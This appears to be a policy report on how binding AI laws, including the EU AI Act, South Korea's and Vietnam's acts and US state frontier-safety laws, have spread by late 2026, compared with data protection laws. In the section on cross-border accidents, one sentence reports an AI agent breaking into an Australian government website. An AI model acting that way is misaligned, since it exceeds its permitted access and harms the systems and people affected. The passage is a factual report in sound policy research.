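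The first months of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models also suggest that companies wait for enforcement. The rules require developers to publish a summary of their training data. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* describes companies that published at most a paragraph or two while the Commission still lacked the power to penalise them. The Commission gained that power in August 2026. Developers that do so little inside the EU before enforcement are unlikely to do more outside it.

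### How the forecasts have held up

| Forecast from 2022 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Act might gain rules for general-purpose models (Siegmann and Anderljung) | Correct |
| Stricter American rules are unlikely to spread instead (Siegmann and Anderljung) | Correct so far, since the US has no general federal AI law |
| China is likelier than the US to copy EU rules (Siegmann and Anderljung) | Unclear, since China has many binding AI rules but built its own system |
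| Other governments will copy parts of the Act (Siegmann and Anderljung) | Partly correct, with few close copies |
| Companies will apply high-risk rules abroad for regulated products and platforms (both) | Untested, because the EU has delayed those rules |
| Most websites will label their chatbots worldwide (Engler) | No measurement yet |

Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast about American rules was correct but incomplete. They asked whether the United States might export stricter rules, but not whether it would press other countries to have weaker ones, as it was doing by late 2026.

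Foreign governments have copied the EU AI Act less than its supporters hoped. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, found that the Act had inspired few imitators. Peru was the main exception, and Canada and Brazil had similar frameworks in draft. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* predicts that the Act will have less influence than the GDPR because governments have more alternatives to copy. Governments writing an AI law today can look to China, South Korea or several American states as well as the EU, whereas the GDPR was the one obvious model for a first privacy law in 2019.

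The evidence is closer to the limited effect Engler predicted than to a repeat of the GDPR. The main reason for caution is that the high-risk rules, where both forecasts expected the strongest effects, have been delayed, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that companies will ignore them. The website study suggests that perhaps a third to two fifths of multinational services would apply a visible EU rule everywhere if it costs little to follow. The share is probably lower for rules that reduce revenue.

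### Laws that countries adopted under pressure

Coercion can spread a law that the adopting countries don't want. Michael (2016), in *International Coercion and the Diffusion of Regulatory Data Protection*, studied one such law. Regulatory data protection gives drug companies exclusive rights over the clinical trial results they submit to regulators, and has nothing to do with personal data. Makers of cheaper generic drugs can't rely on those results for a time, which delays competition and keeps prices high.

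Fourteen rich countries had these rights before 1990, and 60 more had adopted them by the time of the study. Many of the later adopters had no drug industry of their own to benefit. Michael used event-history analysis, which estimates how a country's circumstances affect its adoption hazard, the chance that it adopts a law at a given time if it has not already done so.

Countries that signed a trade agreement with the United States or applied to join the EU were more likely to adopt the rights, even after Michael accounted for other political and economic factors. EU applicants adopted them an average of four years before joining. He found no support for explanations based on learning, mimicry or the influence of international organisations.

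The American trade agreements required these rights, which partly explains the statistical link between the two. Documents from the time are therefore important evidence that the countries would not have adopted the rights anyway. Leaked American diplomatic cables show governments opposing the rights during negotiations and then giving way. EU records show applicants trying to delay the rights for as long as possible.

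Data protection laws spread more through copying than through pressure from trading partners. But the drug-data case shows that a powerful trading partner can get dozens of countries to adopt a rule even when their governments object. If the EU or the United States made an AI law a condition of trade agreements, forecasts based on the privacy record would underestimate how fast such laws could spread. Countries in the EU must already apply the AI Act as a condition of membership.

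### American pressure against digital rules

The United States has recently used access to its market to discourage foreign regulation. In August 2025 President Trump threatened new tariffs on countries with digital taxes or regulations, which he said were designed to harm American technology. In June 2026 he threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposed a digital services tax, a tax on the revenue of large online companies. It was unclear how he would carry this out (Binkley, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tax on European imports*). A month later Trump announced an investigation of the EU under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, the law used for the 2018 tariffs on Chinese goods, according to World Commerce Review's *Europe’s regulatory double bind*.

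*The New Containment Doctrine*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how American negotiators have also put limits on digital regulation into trade agreements with Malaysia, Indonesia, Cambodia and others. CSIS also reports visa restrictions on five Europeans over the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts anti-competitive conduct by the largest online platforms, and its Digital Services Act, which sets platforms' duties for handling illegal content.

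Some governments have changed course, but the evidence that American pressure caused the change varies:

- **Canada** is the clearest case. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's digital services tax. Two days later the Canadian government said it would rescind the tax so that talks could resume.
- **South Korea** is a probable case. President Lee Jae-myung retreated from a campaign promise to regulate online platforms, and a stricter bill gave way to a weaker one. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Losing Steam* links this to fear of damaging trade with the United States, but also describes a worldwide turn towards economic growth and new competition from AI.
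- **The EU** is a doubtful case. It delayed its high-risk AI rules while under American pressure, but many European governments and companies wanted simpler rules anyway.
- **Malaysia, Indonesia and Cambodia** accepted limits in writing. It is unclear whether any of them would otherwise have passed the rules that the agreements discourage.

The details of the EU's changes also count against American pressure as their main cause. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading* reports that the Commission's package of amendments to its digital laws left untouched the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, the laws that had drawn the strongest American criticism. The day before it published the package, the Commission opened three investigations into cloud services under the Digital Markets Act. *The Washington Effect* quotes Politico's report that the EU's 2025 trade deal with the United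 States contained no commitment on digital regulation or digital taxes. Stan's *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (2026) reports that the EU again refused to give way after the June 2026 tariff threat.

None of these cases shows a government abandoning a binding AI law because of an American threat. Canada gave up a tax, and South Korea weakened a bill on platforms. South Korea's AI Basic Act still took effect in January 2026, although with low fines and a grace period. Taxes are also an easier target than AI statutes because they take a measurable sum from a few American companies. An AI law that applies equally to domestic and foreign firms is harder to portray as a trade barrier.

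A tariff threat that the United States probably won't carry out can still discourage a government from passing an AI law. Suppose a country sells $20 billion of goods a year to the United States, and its ministers think an AI law would raise the chance of a 10% tariff by five percentage points. If exports stayed the same, the expected cost would be $100 million a year in extra duties. Copying the AI Act would not save the country money in Europe to offset this. The effect should be largest in countries that depend heavily on American trade.

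American policy could also push some governments toward regulation. Bradford (2025) argued that the American retreat from AI governance gave Europe a chance to lead, and that Europe should not abandon its rules to appease the United States. So far the EU has kept the AI Act but delayed parts of it, which doesn't show that Europe is giving up its rules or that its influence is growing again.

### Do EU-style rules burden poorer countries?

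Some critics think poorer countries should resist European influence for their own sake. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, calls the spread of EU digital rules "regulatory imperialism". It argues that poorer countries had no say in the rules, lack the staff to enforce them, and divert money from new products to compliance. Many also adopted laws like the GDPR without gaining EU adequacy status. ITIF cites Kenya as one example, because its data protection law borrowed heavily from the GDPR although an African Union treaty offered an alternative.

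The concern about capacity is well founded, since some countries enacted privacy laws long before they had a working regulator. ITIF's economic figures are less convincing. It cites a study that linked tighter restrictions on data flows to a 9.1% fall in South Africa's output between 2013 and 2018. But the GDPR applied only from May 2018, and South Africa's own privacy law came into force in 2020, so neither can explain most of that fall. ITIF also treats the GDPR as favouring data localisation (rules that keep data inside a country). The GDPR restricts transfers to countries with weak protection but doesn't generally require companies to store data in Europe.

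Supporters of regulation reply that weak rules also do harm. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, argues that markets alone won't make AI trustworthy when its harms are hard to see and fall on people with little power. It accepts that badly designed rules can burden small companies. In *The False Choice between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, Bradford rejects a general trade-off between the two and attributes Europe's weakness in technology largely to other causes, such as its fragmented market and limited investment capital. But her argument is about rich economies and does not show that a small state could afford to enforce the AI Act.

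Poorer countries have more freedom over AI than they had over personal data, because no adequacy decision depends on their AI laws. Kenya's parliament, for example, could pass a short law on the uses that worry it most and leave out assessments that the country's regulators couldn't review. If many governments do this, the number of binding AI laws could grow steadily, but the laws would resemble one another less than privacy laws do.

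## How far have binding AI laws spread by December 2026?

By early December 2026, the EU, South Korea, Kazakhstan and Vietnam each had a binding general AI law with penalties. Laws of this kind are the most comparable to the privacy laws Greenleaf counts. At least five other countries had a weaker or narrower AI statute. Most of these laws are written in terms of risk, but they place very different duties on companies.

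### The laws and their dates

The table dates each law by its signature or official publication. Tier (a) is any statute written for AI, tier (b) is a binding general law with penalties, and tier (c) is a law that imposes binding safety duties on frontier developers.

| Jurisdiction | Enacted | In force | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | July 2023 | 2023, with detailed rules from January 2026 | (a) |
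| European Union | June 2024 | August 2024, with duties starting in stages until August 2028 | (b) and (c) |
| South Korea | January 2025 | January 2026 | (b) and (c) |
| El Salvador | Early 2025 | 2025 | (a) |
| Japan | June 2025 | June 2025 | (a) |
| Kazakhstan | November 2025 | January 2026 | (b) |
| Vietnam | December 2025 | March 2026 | (b) |
| Taiwan | January 2026 | January 2026 | (a) |
| Russia | July 2026 | September 2026, with the main duties from March 2027 | (a), close to (b) |

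Secondary sources disagree about some of these dates, most seriously for Taiwan. PPC Land, a marketing industry news site, dates Taiwan's act to 8 January 2025. That can't be right, because the same article says the cabinet sent its draft to the legislature in August 2025. The legislature passed the act that December, and it was promulgated in January 2026. The wrong date would make Taiwan look like the first Asian adopter instead of one of the latest.

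Reports on Russia also seem to conflict. Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026) gives September 2026 as the start for most provisions, while *Путин подписал закон о поддержке развития ИИ* (2026), in the Russian parliament's newspaper Парламентская газета, gives March 2027 for the main part. Xinhua's fuller breakdown explains the difference, since the duties on developers and the labelling of AI-generated content start in March 2027. Existing systems are exempt until September 2032 if they keep their data in Russia.

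Assigning laws to tiers also involves some judgement. Japan's act directs companies to cooperate with government measures but sets no fines. Taiwan's act has 20 articles, addressed mainly to the government, and gives ministries two years to bring their own laws into line with it. Binding rules could therefore appear in Taiwanese health or finance law without adding to a count of AI statutes. Peru's 2023 law promotes AI. Its later regulations ban some uses and put duties on high-risk ones, but contain no separate scale of fines.

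Kazakhstan belongs in tier (b). Its law sorts AI systems by risk, bans uses such as social scoring, and requires labels on AI-generated content. A companion law added fines.

Russia's law is the hardest to classify. It covers "large foundation models", meaning general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026), in *Russia’s AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*, describe it as a bargain. Developers can gain state support and protected markets if they are Russian companies, answer users' queries from Russian-owned data centres, and pass an assessment of whether their models conform to Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The government had not adopted the assessment rules by October 2026. The law is binding, but it covers one type of product and tests mainly for loyalty. It doesn't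 belong in tier (c) either, because a billion parameters is far below the frontier and the assessment doesn't test for severe risks.

The table omits China because it has no general AI statute, although its rules bind companies tightly. Its internet regulator and other ministries have issued measures on recommendation algorithms (in force since 2022), synthetic media (January 2023), generative AI services (August 2023) and the labelling of AI-generated content (September 2025). China therefore counts as an early adopter in a forecast about constraints on companies, but it doesn't belong in a series meant to be comparable with Greenleaf's.

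Tier (a) has no clear boundary. An act that funds AI research or criminalises deepfakes would qualify, and on that basis the United States entered the tier with its National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which mainly coordinates federal research. The table leaves out such laws. It may also omit general AI laws in small countries, as Greenleaf's early counts omitted privacy laws that he found years later.

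### Four laws compared

| | EU | South Korea | Vietnam | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Four levels, plus rules for general-purpose models | One special class, "high-impact" AI | Three levels | None |
| Checks before launch | Conformity assessment for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Company's own review, with optional outside certification | Conformity assessment for high-risk systems, by an outside body for some | None |
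| Penalties | Fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover | Fines of up to 30 million won | Compensation for harm, and fines that the government sets separately | None |
| Foreign firms | Covered if they sell in the EU | Covered if they affect Korean users | High-risk providers need a local contact, and some need a local representative | No enforceable duties |

South Korea's law covers many of the same uses as the EU's but regulates them more lightly. PPC Land lists eleven areas of high-impact AI, including hiring, loans, medical devices and biometric analysis in criminal investigations, most of which also appear in the EU's high-risk category. The Korean law bans no uses outright, and CEPA notes that it requires no outside audit or extensive technical documentation and that officials mostly act after a system is on the market.

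The fines differ even more. Both laws require companies to tell people when they are dealing with certain AI systems. A company with €10 billion in annual turnover that fails to do so risks a fine of up to €300 million in the EU, or 3% of its turnover. In South Korea it risks 30 million won, which CEPA converts to about €21,000. The European maximum is more than 14,000 times higher for roughly the same offence. The heaviest Korean penalty that PPC Land reports, up to three years in prison, is for leaking the confidential deliberations of the national AI committee.

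The Korean law can still affect what companies do despite its low fine, because large companies often follow a clear legal duty without a serious threat, and regulators can order changes to a product. But a text comparison like the ones researchers ran on privacy laws would score the two AI laws as related and capture little of the difference in what a company stands to lose.

Vietnam's law is closer to the European model. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design for human supervision. A registered outside body must assess systems on a list drawn up by the prime minister. That list did not yet exist when the law took effect in March 2026, so this requirement, the law's strictest check, did not yet apply to any system.

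Vietnam's law has a compensation rule that the AI Act lacks. If a high-risk system causes damage, the organisation using it must compensate the victim even if it followed all the rules, and can then try to recover the money from the supplier. A hospital in Hanoi might therefore have more reason than one in Lyon to question a supplier about a diagnostic tool, despite Vietnam's smaller fines.

### Vietnam's duties start before Europe's

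Governments that borrow from the AI Act can't yet learn from its results, because its most demanding rules, the duties for high-risk uses, have not taken effect. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, delayed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring. For AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, it delayed them from August 2027 to August 2028. The European Parliament approved the package in June 2026 to help companies comply while keeping the Act's risk-based approach.

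Tridwip (2026), in *EU introduces world's first AI law*, reports that the Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026. Chatbots must identify themselves, generated images and audio must carry machine-readable marks, and organisations must disclose deepfakes and emotion-recognition systems. But 44 of the Act's 113 articles concern high-risk systems, and the main duties in those articles are still a year or more away.

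Vietnam's AI law applied to new systems from 1 March 2026, 21 months before the EU's first high-risk deadline. *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms* (Kashyap, 2026) gives the transition period for systems already in use as 12 months in most sectors and 18 in healthcare, education and finance. Even the longer period ends in September 2027, three months before the European duties begin. Two days before the law took effect, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google asked for an 18-month moratorium, but the law started on schedule.

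This is emulation in the strict sense, because Vietnam adopted a design before anyone had observed its effects. It is better evidence of emulation than the short gaps between similar privacy laws. But Vietnam is a single case, and its government may have had its own reasons, independent of Europe, for wanting documentation from AI suppliers.

The delay could still affect later adopters. A ministry drafting a law in 2027 will be able to study how Vietnam and Korea apply their laws, but it will have hardly any European experience with high-risk systems to draw on. The EU may also amend its high-risk rules again before they apply, which gives a cautious government a reason to wait before copying them.

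### Bills that lapsed or stalled

A list of enacted laws leaves out failed attempts. The earliest serious one outside Europe was Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have regulated "high-impact" systems. It was introduced in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill and lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued. Prorogation ends the session and any pending government bills, so any successor has to start again.

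Brazil's bill is alive but slow. The Senate passed it in December 2024, with categories for excessive-risk and high-risk systems like those in the AI Act. Industry opposition had already weakened some of the high-risk provisions. The bill then went to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, where its progress in 2026 was a series of postponements:

- **June:** The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said that the text was unfinished and that progress depended on talks with the Senate, according to Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*.
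- **July:** Congress put the vote off until after the October elections, as reported in Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).
- **October:** The bill was still before the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).
- **November:** The Chamber again postponed a different technology bill, on digital markets. That bill's rapporteur, the member responsible for steering it, expected a vote the following week, according to Altoé (2026), in *Câmara adia novamente votação do projeto de lei de mercados digitais*. News coverage that month reported no vote on the AI bill.

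Motta had a practical reason to seek agreement first, since any change the Chamber makes sends the text back to the Senate, which can reject the change. Meanwhile, Brazilian companies already face some AI rules. Startupi points to strict and immediate requirements from the electoral court for the 2026 campaign. These are binding, but a survey of national statutes would not include them.

Brazil's AI bill dates from 2023, and privacy bills seem to have stayed pending for about four years on average, so the delay is not unusual. The Canadian case is a better warning, because it shows that a government can support a bill for years and still fail to pass it.

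Other countries have not got as far. Argentina's congress began debating a bill in the spirit of the AI Act in August 2024, according to the IAPP's tracker, which still listed it as a bill in January 2026. In Australia, a parliamentary committee recommended a dedicated law for high-risk uses in November 2024, and the government consulted on mandatory "guardrails". The Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, has since warned against over-regulation, and the standard Australia adopted is voluntary.

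A much broader Russian draft law, published in March 2026, covered individual rights, the duties of suppliers and users, and intellectual property. Kuteynikov and Popovets report that lawyers, businesses and even organisations linked to the government criticised it heavily, partly because different interest groups seemed to have written separate sections. By June the government had replaced it with the narrower bill on foundation models. Counting Russia only as an adopter would leave out the failure of its comprehensive draft.

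### What has changed since the 2025 survey

In a 2025 survey for CEPA, Anda Bologa found few imitators of the AI Act beyond Peru and the drafts in Canada and Brazil. Peru had two AI laws and seventeen bills, but weak oversight. She treated the Canadian bill as pending, although it had already lapsed.

Since then, Kazakhstan and Vietnam have enacted laws that sort AI systems by risk and put heavier duties on the riskier ones. That raises the number of recognisable imitators outside Europe from one to three. Neither country was among Bologa's candidates, and the two she considered closest to the European model, Canada and Brazil, still have no law. Being close to adoption in 2025 was therefore a poor predictor of who would legislate next.

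Most of her other examples have held up. Japan has passed a statute since the survey, but its system remains voluntary in practice. Switzerland rejected the AI Act's approach in favour of targeted changes to existing laws. Norway is incorporating the Act into its own law, but it is doing so because it belongs to the European Economic Area, which takes over most single-market legislation, and not because it independently chose the Act as a model.

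### Why few governments have copied the AI Act

One explanation is that the Act is too complicated to copy. CEPA cites the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo, who describes a "patchwork effect" in a statute that combines product safety audits, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes. The outcomes partly support him. Taiwan's law has only 20 articles, South Korea left out the conformity assessments, and the simplest parts have spread most widely. The EU, China, South Korea, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Russia now all have rules on labelling AI-generated content or disclosing the use of AI. But Vietnam still adopted a shortened version of the high-risk system, just as many countries adopted simplified versions of European privacy law.

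Timing may also be a cause. Bologa cites Marco Almada and Anca Radu, legal scholars at the University of Luxembourg, for the point that the EU moved ahead of international efforts at the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe. Governments that prefer an agreed international text can therefore borrow from those efforts instead of the AI Act. Taiwan, for example, cites the G7's code of conduct in the notes to its act, along with Singapore's framework for generative AI and the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. The EU influenced Taiwan's law, but through voluntary guidelines that predate the AI Act.

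Almada and Radu's main argument, as Ben Crum summarises it, is about the quality of regulation more than its timing. They think the Act tries to protect fundamental rights with product-safety methods that are poorly suited to the task. If other countries copied it, the result could be a worldwide standard that fails to protect those rights. On that view, limited copying might be good for people who want strong protection, but it still counts against a forecast of rapid convergence.

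Compliance costs also discourage countries from copying the EU's rules. The EU makes companies pay for assessments and documentation before they earn anything from a high-risk system, while Britain and Japan let firms release products and watch for problems. The EU's delays suggest that it found the costs hard to defend. Cost is a less convincing explanation for Vietnam, which is much poorer but chose to require assessments before launch. Governments also differ in whether they expect to host AI developers or mainly to buy from them. A country of buyers can impose documentation duties that fall largely on foreign suppliers.

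Ben Crum, a political scientist in Amsterdam (not the Crum who studied the texts of privacy laws), argues in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025) that "experimentalist governance" describes AI regulation better than the Brussels effect does. In this model, each government tries its own approach to a shared problem, watches what happens elsewhere and borrows the parts that seem to work. No government sets the standard for everyone. Rules may eventually converge, but only where experience favours the same solution.

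He gives two main reasons. The first is that regulators know much less about AI's risks than they knew about privacy, which had a long legal history before the internet. The AI Act therefore prescribes procedures and leaves much of the substance to later standards and codes of practice. It also combines two strategies, with national authorities supervising most high-risk systems and a central EU office supervising general-purpose models. A foreign legislature that copied the Act would be adopting an approach that is still being worked out.

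His other reason is that privacy rules spread through a few large platforms that served the whole world, whereas AI applications lack the same network effects and companies can adapt them for each country. This seems right for a hiring tool or a medical device, but it fits the most capable models less well because a handful of developers make them and supply many of the applications.

Crum expected other governments to copy the Act's clearest rules, especially its bans, and to leave the rest. The spread of labelling duties and Kazakhstan's bans on certain uses match that prediction. He also thought companies would want regulation because it makes customers trust their products. The request for a moratorium in Vietnam fits this second prediction poorly, although asking for more time doesn't necessarily mean opposing a law.

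The weakness of his theory is that different laws don't prove that governments are learning from each other. The laws of South Korea, Russia and Vietnam could differ simply because the countries have different industries and political systems. Amendments that cite foreign results, such as a Korean revision based on how Vietnam's assessments had worked, would be evidence for experimentalism. It is too early to expect many such amendments, because most of these laws are under a year old.

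Lack of time may explain the limited copying so far as much as any of these theories does. If an AI bill takes as long as a typical privacy bill, a government that started drafting when the AI Act passed in mid-2024 would finish around mid-2028. The absence of an adequacy test and American pressure against digital rules may slow it further. Limited copying after two and a half years is therefore weak evidence that copying will stay limited.

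### Treaties and voluntary codes

Governments can also commit to AI rules through international agreements. In September 2024, the Council of Europe, whose Convention 108 helped spread data protection, opened for signature a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU, the United States and the United Kingdom signed on the first day. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and had not done so by the end of 2025.

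Ratification would not necessarily add a country to tier (b). The treaty is written mainly for public authorities and lets each party choose how to address the risks from private companies. Switzerland plans to implement it by adjusting existing laws, an approach CEPA describes as a way to avoid European-style requirements. Convention 108 was a closer template for legislation, because it required its parties to put basic data protection principles into their own law. The AI treaty might make countries' goals more alike while their statutes stay different.

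Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a different route in July 2025, a World AI Cooperation Organization that would be based in Shanghai and emphasize sharing AI's benefits with developing countries. The proposed organization would be a forum for cooperation on technology and standards, and it offers no model law for members to enact. It competes with the EU mainly for influence over governments that have not yet chosen an approach. Agreement between the largest AI powers looks distant. Senado Notícias reports that Presidents Trump and Xi ruled out AI regulation when they met in late September 2026.

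Voluntary commitments have spread furthest. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which produced the code of conduct that Taiwan's law cites, includes 66 countries and regions, according to PPC Land. But only 25 companies had published reports under its voluntary scheme by March 2026. Such commitments could delay binding laws if governments decide that joining a voluntary process is enough.

### The adoption hazard so far

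The adoption hazard for AI laws can be calculated in the same way as for privacy laws. The calculation covers the 2.35 years from August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force, to early December 2026. The pool is Taiwan and the 166 UN members outside the EU. Peru and the United States already had a tier (a) statute, which leaves 165 countries that could have adopted one.

In tier (b), South Korea, Kazakhstan and Vietnam adopted laws, so the number of countries without one fell from 167 to 164. Three adoptions in 389 country-years, accumulated over 2.35 years, give a hazard of 0.8% a year.

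| Tier | New adopters outside the EU | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Any AI statute | 7 | 1.8% |
| (b) Binding general law with penalties | 3 | 0.8% |
| (b) if Russia is included | 4 | 1.0% |
| (c) Safety duties on frontier developers | 1 (South Korea) | 0.3% |

These rates are minimums, because any law missing from the list would raise them. Including territories in the pool, as Greenleaf does, would lower them slightly, to 0.7% for tier (b). Treating China's measures as a law would hardly change the rates, since most of the measures predate August 2024 and China would only drop out of the pool.

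There were so few adoptions that chance could have changed the result a great deal. If countries adopted independently at a constant rate, three adoptions would be consistent with a true hazard of about 0.2% to 2.3% a year (95% interval), and the one adoption in tier (c) with a hazard of almost zero to 1.4%. Governments influence one another, so the uncertainty is wider than these intervals.

Even so, binding AI laws have spread much more slowly than privacy laws have in the 2020s, contrary to a common assumption. The hazard for privacy laws has been about 10% a year this decade. At that rate, about 37 countries outside the EU would have adopted a tier (b) law since August 2024, but only three or four did. The pace of AI laws is much closer to that of early privacy laws, for which the hazard among countries outside today's EU was about 0.2% a year in the 1970s and 0.5% in the 1980s. Binding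 AI laws have probably started faster than privacy laws did, though this is based on very few cases.

Five of the seven new tier (a) adopters are in Asia, including all three in tier (b), whereas Europe dominated the first two decades of privacy law. Adoption shows no sign yet of accelerating. Kazakhstan, Vietnam and Taiwan enacted their laws within about two months of each other around the end of 2025, but Russia is the only country in the table to have enacted one since.

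## Where does the comparison fail for frontier AI safety rules?

Safety rules for frontier AI, the third tier of AI law, bind perhaps a dozen companies in the world, whereas a data protection law binds almost every organisation in a country. Only the EU and South Korea have enacted such safety rules at national level or above. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes those enacted by California, New York and Illinois.

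The spread of data protection laws is a weaker guide to frontier AI safety rules than to general AI laws. Some differences make worldwide regulation harder, while others mean it would take far fewer laws.

### The rules so far

Most of these laws define a frontier model partly by how many computing operations its developer used to train it.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
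| EU AI Act, rules on models with "systemic risk" | More than 10^25 operations (a presumption), or a Commission decision | Test the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from cyberattack | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, summarise risks from internal use every three months | $1 million per violation |
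| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | Similar, but with incident reports within 72 hours, registration and a fee | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 operations, plus two further conditions | Identify, assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, send results to the science minister | 30 million won (about $20,300) |
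| China's rules on generative AI | None based on computing; they cover services open to the public | Register models, moderate content, label output, verify users | Suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws |

The EU's duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. According to *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Euronews, 2026), Brussels became the world's top AI regulator that day. The fine in the table comes from *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). The Commission can also conduct its own evaluation of a model and take it off the European market.

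California's SB 53 is about catastrophic risk. The full text (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading control. The law sets no safety standard for models and gives officials no power to stop a release. Each large developer writes its own safety framework, and the attorney general can sue a developer that doesn't follow it.

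New York's law was at first stricter than California's. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required yearly independent audits and allowed fines of up to $30 million. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how amendments in March 2026 removed the ban and the audits, cut the fines by 90% and adopted California's definitions almost word for word. The two states therefore converged mostly on the weaker text, when California's law had been in force for less than three months and nobody could yet judge its results.

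South Korea's law shows why a count of adopters can mislead. Its frontier rules apply only to a system that meets all three conditions listed in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026): it was trained with at least 10^26 operations, uses state-of-the-art technology, and threatens broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that when the law took effect in January 2026, the government believed no existing model met them. Even a model that did would face little pressure during the law's grace period, although the US Commercial Service's guide *South Korea AI Basic Act* notes an exception for cases of serious social harm. South Korea therefore counts as a third-tier adopter even though its frontier rules may not yet have constrained any developer.

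Chinese companies have to register their models with the government and meet stricter rules on content and user verification than companies elsewhere, according to Seth Hays, a newsletter author quoted by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn in March 2026. These requirements are binding, but like Russia's loyalty assessment, they don't belong in the third tier because they deal mainly with what a model tells the public.

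The penalties also differ widely. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue risks a fine of up to $600 million in the EU, as much as it would risk for 600 separate violations in California.

### Most of the frontier, few of the countries

The next table applies these thresholds to eight leading developers. It assumes that each of the five American companies has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earns well over $500 million a year.

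| Developer | EU | California, and New York from 2027 | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (United States) | Yes | Yes | No model in scope in January 2026 | No |
| Mistral (France) | Yes | At most the lighter duties | No model in scope in January 2026 | No |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (China) | Only if they offer a large enough model there | At most the lighter duties | No model in scope in January 2026 | Registration and content rules |

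The lighter duties apply to companies that exceed the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold. In California, these companies must publish a basic report on each new model and disclose critical incidents, but SB 53's civil penalty applies only to large developers.

California's law therefore fully binds five of the eight developers, and the EU's law binds at least six for the models they offer in Europe. A country count captures almost none of this coverage. If the EU counts as one jurisdiction, only two of 168 (1.2%) are adopters, and the United States is not among them because Congress has passed no frontier law.

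A new law can also change one measure much more than the other. Suppose the American companies account for 80% of frontier development, the Chinese ones for 15% and Mistral for 5%. California's SB 53 alone would then cover 80%. If fifty countries without a frontier developer copied SB 53 and applied it only to companies based there, the country count would rise from 2 to 52, but coverage wouldn't change.

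The concentration of frontier developers could make regulation easier. Well over a hundred legislatures had to pass data protection laws before most people were covered, whereas rules in the United States, China and the EU could reach nearly every frontier developer. But coverage that depends on so few laws is also fragile, because a single act of Congress could override the state laws that now provide most of that coverage.

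The concentration of frontier AI development also makes the privacy base rate less useful. An adoption hazard averages the decisions of about 200 governments, so it can help predict how many will act in a decade. It is very little help in predicting whether Congress will act, and that decision matters more for coverage than all the others combined.

### Accidents that cross borders

A data protection law helps the citizens of the country that enacts it even if its neighbours have none, but a frontier safety law protects a country only from the developers that the law reaches. For example, in September 2026 OpenAI told the Australian government that an AI agent had broken into a government website. Australia had no law requiring such a report, and 김 writes that the government later judged the company's disclosure insufficient.

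Governments may also do too little to regulate frontier AI safety because much of the benefit goes to people in other countries. California's rules reduce the risk that an AI accident harms Australians, who bear none of the cost of those rules. A small country can reasonably leave AI safety rules to other governments, which it could not do with the protection of its citizens' medical records.

The contrast is only partial, because personal data also crosses borders. The EU responded by restricting transfers to countries with weak protection, but its AI rules have no equivalent restriction. Rules can also reduce risk substantially even if they miss one developer. Suppose ten developers each have a 1% chance of causing a severe accident in a year, and good rules would halve that chance. The total risk is about 10% with no rules, 5% if the rules cover everyone, and 5.5% if they cover nine of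 the ten, so partial coverage achieves nine tenths of the benefit.

That result depends on the tenth developer behaving like the others. If it gained customers by taking fewer precautions, and its own risk rose to 5%, the total would be 9.5%, almost as high as with no rules. Partial coverage therefore reduces risk much more if the uncovered developers are behind the frontier than if they are competing for the lead.

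### Slow laws and fast models

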